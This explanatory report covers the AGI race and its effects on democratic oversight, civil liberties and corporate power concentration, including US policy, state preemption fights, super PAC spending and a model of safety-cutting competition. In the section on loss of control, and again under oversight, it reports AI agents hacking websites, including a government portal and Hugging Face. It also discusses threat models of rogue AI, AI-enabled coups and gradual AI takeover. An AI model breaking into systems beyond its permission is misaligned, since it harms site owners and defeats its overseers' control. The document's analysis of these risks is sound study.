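# How a fast, concentrated race to AGI affects democracy, civil liberties and the balance of power

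## What is the AGI race, and what is it said to do to democracy?

The AGI race is the competition among companies and states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI is, roughly, AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. A handful of American companies are racing against one another, and the United States government describes itself as racing against China. Supporters of the race expect the winner to gain wealth, military strength and the power to set standards for everyone else. Critics, including computer scientists, philosophers and economists, argue that the race endangers self-government even in the country that wins. They worry about who would hold power over whom if AI did much of the work that now requires millions of people to cooperate.

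### What the terms mean

Writers disagree about what counts as AGI. *AGI and Democracy* (2024), by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal, defines it as a nonbiological system that performs any cognitive function at least as well as the median person. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, sets a higher standard, requiring a system to match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. Others reserve the term for a system that beats the best human minds at everything, which comes close to what most writers call superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain. Two people may therefore disagree about whether AGI is near or dangerous because one means a system about as able as a competent person and the other means one that surpasses everyone.

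"Frontier AI" is a more modest term that means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date, whatever they can do. An AI provider is a company that builds these systems or sells access to them.

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability grows once it approaches or passes human level. An AGI that arrived late and then improved abruptly might leave a legislature less time to react than one that arrived early and improved slowly. The fastest takeoff that writers discuss is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, and the improved systems then do that research better. Rendall and colleagues think that the heavy use of AI coding agents to build AI may already be an early stage of this. They also cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before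 they change an economy.

Civil liberties are protections of the individual against the state, such as privacy, free speech, assembly and due process. Democratic backsliding happens when people already in office gradually weaken elections, courts, the press and other checks on their power. A government can damage civil liberties without weakening democracy, or the reverse, at least for a while. For example, it may read its citizens' messages and still count their votes honestly.

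### Who is racing, and towards what

The race between companies is easier to establish, because the companies announce it. When Lazar and Pascal wrote, five of the world's seven most valuable companies had an explicit mission to achieve AGI. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of an argument against building AGI, describes them as racing with little meaningful regulation or outside oversight.

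The race between states is harder to assess. In a joint congressional report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run them) are already widely used across the American economy. They perform near the frontier and cost less. The committee also attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports a second congressional body's conclusion, from the same month, that China remains well behind in computing power, mainly because of American export controls. Chinese companies therefore seem close behind in model capabilities but further behind in the computing power needed to build the next models.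 Both bodies treat China as a rival, by mandate or by habit, which is a reason to treat their account of Chinese motives with some care.

It is unclear whether China is also racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. President Xi Jinping prefers to speak of open-source models and a "symphony of international cooperation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Public statements are weak evidence about a secret programme, and the House committee regards the free release of Chinese models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them. But competing for customers and influence does not necessarily mean racing to AGI.

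### How the race became official policy

In November 2024, the idea that the United States must be the first to reach AGI entered official advice. It came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China. The top recommendation of the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members voted to approve, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report recommended giving the executive branch broad multiyear authority to sign contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. It used a demanding definition of AGI, as systems that would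 "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

The language spread without such a programme. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners the following February, found a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China at a time when neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate the industry much. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. Its opening, as quoted by Asia Times, states that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain the economic and military benefits. This is a clear official statement of the winner-take-most belief that whoever leads captures most of the profit or power. The plan puts removing "red tape and onerous regulation" first among its steps for speeding up innovation.

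Donald Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative, according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* (2025), and Vice President JD Vance had warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. In the White House's announcement of the plan (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable". David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, promised in the same announcement to put American workers at the centre and to avoid "Orwellian uses of AI", so the administration was evidently aware of the civil-liberties objection.

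By the autumn of 2026 Trump had shortened the doctrine to "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a line that Rendall and colleagues quote. On 19 November, he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology "superintelligence", which is now his administration's preferred word for AI in general, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

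The stated goal of the race has thus changed more than once. In 2024 it was AGI in a strict sense, in 2025 the largest "ecosystem", and in 2026 a superintelligence that the president says Americans have already invented. The conclusion that the country must win and that rules are a handicap has not changed. The White House compared the contest with the space race, which had a recognisable end, but nobody has said how a country would know that it had won the largest ecosystem for good.

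In a stronger form of the belief, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Rendall and colleagues take this seriously but also report doubts. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against ASI, and others expect spies to erase any lead. Whether the belief is true matters a great deal for war and peace but less for domestic politics, because a government that holds a false belief about the stakes will still legislate on it.

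### Speed, concentration and the idea of a contest

The race has three separate features that critics often treat as one, though each can do harm alone: the speed of AI development, the concentration of power in a few hands, and the framing of AI as a contest that must be won.

Fast progress could overwhelm institutions even if a hundred companies shared the market equally and politicians never invoked competition with China. Keep The Future Human expects AGI to disrupt labour far too quickly for society to adjust. Lazar and Pascal fear that new problems will arise faster than people can process them, so people will hand the decisions to AI. Neither concern depends on one company having a monopoly.

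Slowing down may not be enough, because power could also become concentrated gradually, and even as a result of caution. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an essay for the Journal of Democracy, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) favours strict regulation of the most dangerous systems. But he concedes that licences and limits on open release could leave a few laboratories with "dangerously excessive power".

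Officials can cite a rival as a reason to delay regulation whether or not that rival is racing. But framing AI development as a contest does not always favour the largest companies. The Action Plan also encourages open-source and open-weight AI, and the House committee wants an American open-weight alternative to the Chinese models, both for the sake of beating China. Distributing models widely may create other dangers, but it does not give one provider exclusive control.

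In practice, speed, concentration and talk of a race reinforce one another. The USCC's proposal would have combined them in a single programme, with public money for speed, large contracts for leading companies and a race as the stated purpose. The distinction still matters because a remedy for one may not address the others. Antitrust law would do little to slow development, and a pause would leave today's leading companies in the lead. Even if governments stopped talking about a race, companies would still face pressure from their investors.

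### The case as a series of claims

Critics seldom set out their whole argument in order. Reconstructed, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Governments that believe they must win weaken or postpone rules on AI, and public oversight of its development declines.
2. The leading providers become so large and so necessary that they acquire political power of their own.
3. AI replaces workers or makes them easy to replace, and they lose bargaining power.
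4. Governments that depend less on their citizens' work, taxes and military service have less reason to answer to them.
5. AI does the watching and policing that once took many officials, so repression becomes cheaper.
6. Demagogues, leaders who win support through fear, anger and falsehood and turn it against institutional checks, find it easier to win and keep office.
7. A small group uses AI in place of the many people whose cooperation a coup once needed, and seizes power outright.

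In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) proposes a mechanism behind the claims about oversight, providers, workers and citizens. In his account, geopolitical rivalry and a desperate need for growth push policymakers to create a separate legal sphere for AI companies. This privilege gives the companies an advantage in acquisitions, and they take over energy, logistics and other industries. The state partners with them because their systems affect national security. The companies can then punish a disfavoured firm, or a whole country, by denying it essential applications. Meanwhile, capable AI and robots end the mutual dependence between capital and labour. A country's output and military power no longer depend on its population size, so its elites lose their reason to pay for public education or a basic income.

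Carvalho himself calls this scenario a tail risk. He supports it with reasoning and historical analogy, which can show that an outcome is conceivable but not how likely it is. The closest precedent he finds is the cultural devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism. He also concedes that the dominance of a few companies depends on how hard it is for others to catch up with the best models, whereas the claim that elites would no longer need everyone else does not. Fierce competition among providers would therefore undercut the claim about their political power but not the claim about elites.

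The claims share a view of how power works. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes political power as largely a result of other kinds, since economic, military and ideological power all tend to convert into it. The essay also counts political power among the classic means of redistributing the others, and so considers it the one most worth defending.

Bengio writes mainly about repression. Governments could use AI to monitor cameras and online conversation, and to run policing and weapons, which would strengthen their hold on power. He also argues against trusting any single country, even a democracy, with the most advanced systems, because everyone else would be exposed if a political upheaval crippled democracy there. The political theorist Danielle Allen and the economist Glen Weyl, whose essay appears with his in the Journal of Democracy's *Safeguarding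 Democracy for the AI Era*, fear that either democratic control over key state functions will collapse or political and economic power will be concentrated in the hands of the few.

Lazar and Pascal argue that the people are sovereign in a democracy and AGI would transform everyone's life, so it is "self-evidently undemocratic" for a few people at very few companies to choose to build it. This seems too quick, because democracies let private firms develop most inventions without asking voters first, and few people think the jet engine is illegitimate for that reason. The argument therefore depends on the scale of the expected change, along with their example of human cloning, where societies did hold back. An elected American government has since endorsed the race, so the companies are no longer choosing entirely alone. But a policy of national dominance in AI does not settle whether citizens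 want AGI at all, and Lazar and Pascal still have a case on that narrower point. They are also unimpressed by companies that consult the public, since whoever invites "democratic inputs" keeps control of the agenda. They would add deep democratic oversight and a public counterpart to private research.

Other critics include researchers and figures on both the American left and right. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would undermine liberal democracy as well as risk war, and researchers at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, have studied how AI could enable a coup. On the left, the AI Now Institute treats AI chiefly as a matter of corporate power. On the right, Senator Josh Hawley and the broadcaster Steve Bannon attack the technology companies on behalf of workers. Some of the concern comes from inside the laboratories. OpenAI's 2018 charter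 commits the company to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI is in the race nonetheless, and people who take the danger seriously often conclude, unlike the critics, that the right people should build AGI first.

### Misuse by people and loss of control to AI

All seven claims are about people who use AI against other people, or who no longer need them. Much of the public argument about advanced AI is instead about a system that escapes human control altogether. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) distinguishes the concentration of power among strong actors from loss of control to rogue AIs and from the destruction that weak actors might cause. Carvalho puts the contrast more bluntly, as "Humans vs Humans" rather than AI against humans, and asks who will control those who control the AI.

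Loss of control has now been reported in practice. Hürriyet Daily News reports that OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks online, hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and that other laboratories then reported similar incidents. Preventing such incidents would not solve the political problem and might make it worse, because an AI that obeyed its owner perfectly would be extremely useful to a tyrant, even though an engineer would consider it safe.

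Lazar and Pascal imagine an AGI that is better than people at designing and enforcing rules. Clubs, schools and workplaces adopt it first, then the agencies that run health care, criminal justice and elections, until people let it set their priorities too. This danger does not fit either earlier description neatly, because no machine rebels and nobody stages a coup. Lazar and Pascal expect human supervision to fail here even if engineers build the controls, because decades of work on automation suggest that people who merely oversee a machine do not intervene well at critical moments.

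Policies that reduce one of the two main dangers can worsen the other. Keeping the strongest systems in few hands and their workings secret might reduce the risk of rogue AI, but spreading them might better guard against tyranny. In 2023, to address both dangers, Bengio proposed a network of independent nonprofit laboratories across several democracies, with rules against using their AI for military or economic dominance. If one member country fell to an autocrat, or let a dangerous system loose, the others would have comparable AI to resist it.

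## Does racing weaken public oversight of AI?

Public oversight means that people outside the AI companies can find out what developers are doing and make them change it. Legislators, regulators, courts and journalists share this work. Critics say that a race weakens oversight by making delay look like partial defeat. Once a company or an official names a rival, every month a developer spends on a safety test becomes a month in which the rival can catch up. Testing rules, disclosure and public consultation all take time, so politicians begin to see them as disadvantages, and whoever proposes one must show that it is worth falling behind for. Opponents can then call for oversight to be postponed without arguing that it is bad in itself.

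It is harder to tell whether the race changes what people do or only gives them a respectable reason to do what they already wanted. A company that dislikes regulation would presumably dislike it even without a Chinese competitor.

### Who names the rival

*When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines technology companies as power brokers in the US-China race. In *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article that draws on the paper, Lu traces the argument about racing China back to when few people in Washington talked about AGI. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying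 to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

Companies and investors later used the same argument against specific bills. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests before the release of powerful models, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a group that Meta funds ran advertisements about the race while its chief executive warned against a patchwork of state laws. In its submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. The AI Now Institute finds that industry and security officials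 also use the race to resist antitrust and data-privacy rules.

Lu's most telling evidence is that people have used the race to justify opposite policies. Officials under President Biden, some of whom thought AGI was close, cited the race as a reason to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Several of Trump's officials reject the idea that AGI is close and cite the race as a reason to sell American technology as widely as possible. Nvidia, which makes the chips, also says that America wins by sharing. Because the race can be used to justify whichever policy someone wants, it probably did not produce either policy by itself.

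The research has limits, however. Lu acknowledges that some advocates sincerely fear China. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which financed several of the organisations that shaped Biden's policy. Evidence that lobbyists used an argument does not show that it persuaded anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but he stressed a different objection, that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them.

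### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the standard mathematical model of how competitors cut precautions even when all of them would be safer if none did. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set by chance between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

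A team receives 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, it receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more.

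Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1 both begin with complete safety. If one team lowers its safety level *s* by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Because winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, this raises its expected payoff by about 0.01. The cut also adds a slight risk to the half of races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore gains overall by cutting safety, and the other team has the same reason to do it. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because it more often ends in disaster. At *s* = 0.5, the gain from another 0.01 cut has fallen to 0.005, the same as the loss, so both teams stop.

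The chance of disaster is now 50 per cent. Each team still wins half the time, but its expected payoff has dropped from 0.5 to 0.25. The chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information increases the risk of disaster. If both teams in the example know each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. The leading team then sets its safety at its lead divided by *e*, so it takes few precautions when a rival is close behind. This complicates the case for transparency as a remedy, but the result concerns what competitors know about one another's progress. A regulator could learn about a developer's safety tests without telling rivals how far ahead the developer is.

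The model concerns safety precautions and includes no voters, legislature or regulator, so it applies to democratic oversight only by analogy. The analogy may understate the problem in one respect. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the model assumes that a disaster hurts all the firms equally, which gives each of them some reason to be careful. Weak oversight mainly harms citizens, who are not players in the model, and a company may benefit from it even if it loses the race. Even a shared danger does not necessarily restrain competitors. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), those who fear coming second deploy early however large the catastrophe would be.

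The analogy exaggerates in another respect. A law can bind every domestic competitor at once, so no American company has to lose ground to another by obeying it. The argument therefore relies heavily on China, whose developers Congress cannot regulate. But the handicap depends on the rule. Having to stop training for a year would set American companies back far more than having to publish a safety plan, and people who talk about a race tend to treat the two alike.

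### What earlier emergencies left behind

Critics also worry that oversight lost during a race will not return afterwards. The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known version of this argument in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that the American government gained powers in each major crisis of the twentieth century and kept some of them afterwards, because officials had an interest in the new programmes, courts had approved them, and citizens had grown used to them. For example, employers still deduct income tax from wages under a system that Congress adopted in 1943 to pay for the Second World War.

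The Manhattan Project, which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission chose as its model for AGI, is a closer precedent. Congress funded the atomic bomb, but only a few members knew what the money was for. When Harry Truman's Senate committee on war spending began asking about the project's plants, Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to stop. Truman learned the details only after he became president.

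After the war, Congress restored part of the oversight and made part of the secrecy permanent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred control of nuclear energy from the army to a civilian commission, supervised by a joint committee of Congress. The act also created the category of "restricted data", which still exists and covers information about making nuclear weapons from the moment anyone produces it, even if no official has classified it. A similar rule for AI would prevent outside researchers from checking developers' claims, though it might be justified for a system that could help someone build a weapon.

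Emergency powers sometimes end. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 and abolished them in 1952, seven years after the war, when a motorist had refused to show his and the Lord Chief Justice had criticised their continued use. In the United States, Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after Watergate, and ended the powers that presidents still drew from emergencies going back to 1933, though presidents have since declared dozens of new emergencies. Both countries removed the powers only after the emergency had plainly passed. If an AI race had no agreed finish, critics could not argue that the emergency was over.

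Higgs's argument only partly fits AI. He described a government that grows at the expense of private citizens and firms, whereas much of the present complaint is that the government does too little to control private firms. His account fits a state-run AGI programme, or a president who claims powers that Congress has not given him, better than it fits ordinary deregulation.

### The attempt to override state law

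Both kinds of complaint apply to the fight over preemption, the legal term for federal law displacing state law. There is no general federal law on AI, so the states have written most of the rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump tried to do by executive order some of what the Senate had refused. He told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds.

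More attempts to override state AI laws followed in 2026. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of the administration's main actions was a law passed by Congress. EPIC, a civil-liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state law.

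However, lawsuits can put pressure on lawmakers even without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act. Before any judge ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public and, according to EPIC, removes many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had expressed reservations about the original act when he signed it in 2024.

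Congress has moved away from a broad override of state AI laws. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have preempted some state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would stop states from placing new duties on developers of the largest models for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan announced a revision that would let stricter state laws stand. That month the National Governors Association also asked Congress to let states keep protecting consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no broad override.

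The race looks more like a justification than a cause here. At a panel in December, Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, said that companies face conflicting state rules on age verification and that the cost falls hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The merit of those complaints doesn't depend on whether China has an AI industry. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, cited the pace of AI as a reason to oppose the three-year freeze. He said that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" and that states would be unable to respond to new risks.

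### Promises in place of rules

Anthropic's change of policy is more plausibly an effect of the race itself. In February 2026 the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models improve. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The leading team's caution in the Armstrong model also depends on its lead. Anthropic may have had commercial reasons as well, but its stated condition only makes sense if it has a rival. Still, the public lost only a promise, which no voter or regulator could have enforced and which the company could withdraw by editing its own document.

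The European Union's delay of its AI rules is less closely connected to AGI. Its AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and most of these duties were to begin in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force that July moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission wanted to help European companies compete, but it also said the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready. Competition probably made the delay easier to justify, but it does not explain the late standards, and postponing duties on hiring software would do little to help anyone reach AGI first. The same law also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

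On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026), the force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies.

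SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to deadlines under the accord when their representatives met officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Each committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the same date. These steps could uncover faults, but the company hires the auditor and the committee belongs to its own board, so the arrangement resembles corporate governance more than public oversight. An intelligence chief also seems an odd choice to lead a body meant to consult the public, although he may be well placed to judge threats from abroad.

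The race did not prevent the accord, and it may only partly explain why the accord is voluntary. In November Trump said he was open to "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. That objection is about money and would apply even to a country with no rivals. Trump also said that he and Xi Jinping both wanted moderate safety rules. If the Chinese government adopted comparable rules, American companies would find it harder to argue that regulation hands China the lead. So far there is little to verify. The two leaders' agreement on human control of military AI did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

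### Money in the midterm elections

AI companies and their investors can also weaken oversight by influencing which legislators get elected. In 2026 they did this mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic, wants stricter rules. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

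Their largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, but he lost. Because more was spent for him than against him, his defeat is weak evidence that money decided the result, though it may still frighten other legislators.

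Win rates are not much better evidence. Of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. The Intercept's analysis of campaign records, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Spending on likely winners may make them more willing to listen to the super PACs later, but election results would not show this. The analysis also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. If so, voters were less able to see who was trying to influence them.

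The AI industry's money failed in its most visible general-election test. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Democrats took both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A national swing of that size had many causes, so the result was hardly a referendum on AI, but it does show that voters can reject candidates the industry supports.

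Leading the Future uses the race as an argument, opposing policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Yet the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent $166 million in the same elections, about three times as much, without any comparable race. Ordinary commercial interest can explain a great deal of political spending. In *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues that large platforms see regulators and courts as obstacles to growth, while populist leaders see them as obstacles to decisive action, so both gain when those institutions weaken. This explanation doesn't depend on a foreign rival. The race could still add to the pressure on oversight, but if Fortunato is right, ending it would leave much of that pressure in place.

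### Oversight that grew during the race

States adopted more AI rules as the race intensified, whereas a simple version of the critics' claim would predict fewer. CCIA, which opposes a patchwork of state rules, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. In September 2025, a year after SB 1047 was vetoed, California adopted a narrower law by the same legislator, Scott Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Illinois and New York have also passed frontier-AI laws. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, even though its architect lost his race for Congress. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA asked him to veto it.

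The race may still have influenced what these laws contain. California moved from a bill that required safety tests to a law that relies mainly on disclosure, and Colorado moved from testing requirements towards notices. Disclosure helps citizens and journalists, but it gives nobody the authority to stop a dangerous release. Legislators had other reasons to compromise, including the cost of compliance and uncertainty about which tests work, so it would be rash to attribute the change to fear of China.

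The Federal Trade Commission, which proposed in July to displace state AI laws, has also opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI companies, according to an official cited in Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). An investigation can force a company to produce documents, which none of the voluntary promises does. But both inquiries are recent, and neither is a permanent system of supervision.

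Some of the racing companies have asked for rules themselves. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety regulation in September. Such a request fits the Armstrong model, in which every team would be better off if all of them took more care. It also fits a less public-spirited aim, since a single national law could replace stricter state ones. A company's motive can be judged by whether it supports a federal law that leaves stronger state rules in place. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that the rival super PACs disagree on this point.

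Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. The newsletter Obsolete points to a difficulty with this position. Amodei has suggested that representative governments might one day contribute to the document that guides the behaviour of Anthropic's models, but said he would not do this now "because the legislative process is so slow". He has also said that joint oversight by several democracies would take years, while writing that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. On that schedule, the public would be consulted only after the technology had been built. Amodei is cautious because he fears that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. His complaint about legislatures is also unrelated to China, since they would be just as slow if Anthropic had no competitors.

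The new Congress will meet in January 2027, and Democrats have promised hearings on AI companies, chip exports and surveillance. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's revised bill would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. If the bill passes both houses, it will still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house, and Democrats do not have that majority on their own.

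## Does frontier AI concentrate power in a few companies?

Much of the economy, including the government, already relies on the companies that any new law on AI providers would apply to. Critics expect this dependence to give the providers political power, but the evidence so far is mixed. Only a few companies can build frontier models, but they often overtake one another, and all of them depend on chip suppliers that have hardly any competitors. A provider may also have power that its market share does not reflect, such as the power to decide who can use its most capable model.

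### How concentrated the industry is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Four firms with equal shares have an HHI of 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly has an HHI of 10,000. American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses this scale to compare the stages of AI production as of July 2026.

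| Stage | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies together) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

One firm also supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, the specialised chips used to train and run models. On these figures, the companies that attract most political attention are in the least concentrated part of the industry.

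However, the figure for models is the weakest of the five. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many providers. Its users have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and the count leaves out ChatGPT subscribers and companies that buy directly from a provider. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of the activity, which would be surprising for the market as a whole. An older estimate, based on spending, gave ChatGPT and Microsoft's AI services, which both ran on OpenAI's models, 69 per cent of the market at the end of 2023 (Korinek and Vipra, 2024, *Concentrating Intelligence*). The market has certainly opened up since then, but probably not as far as the OpenRouter figure suggests.

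*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) measures concentration by the number of ties between organisations instead of by sales. Cen and colleagues used a language model to extract investments, supply contracts and other ties from more than 13,000 public documents. The best-connected tenth of companies held about 80 per cent of the ties, and concentration has risen since the end of 2023 even as more companies joined the network. But the search began with 36 large model providers, so it was bound to find many ties around them. The count also gives a minor partnership the same weight as a contract worth billions. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration.

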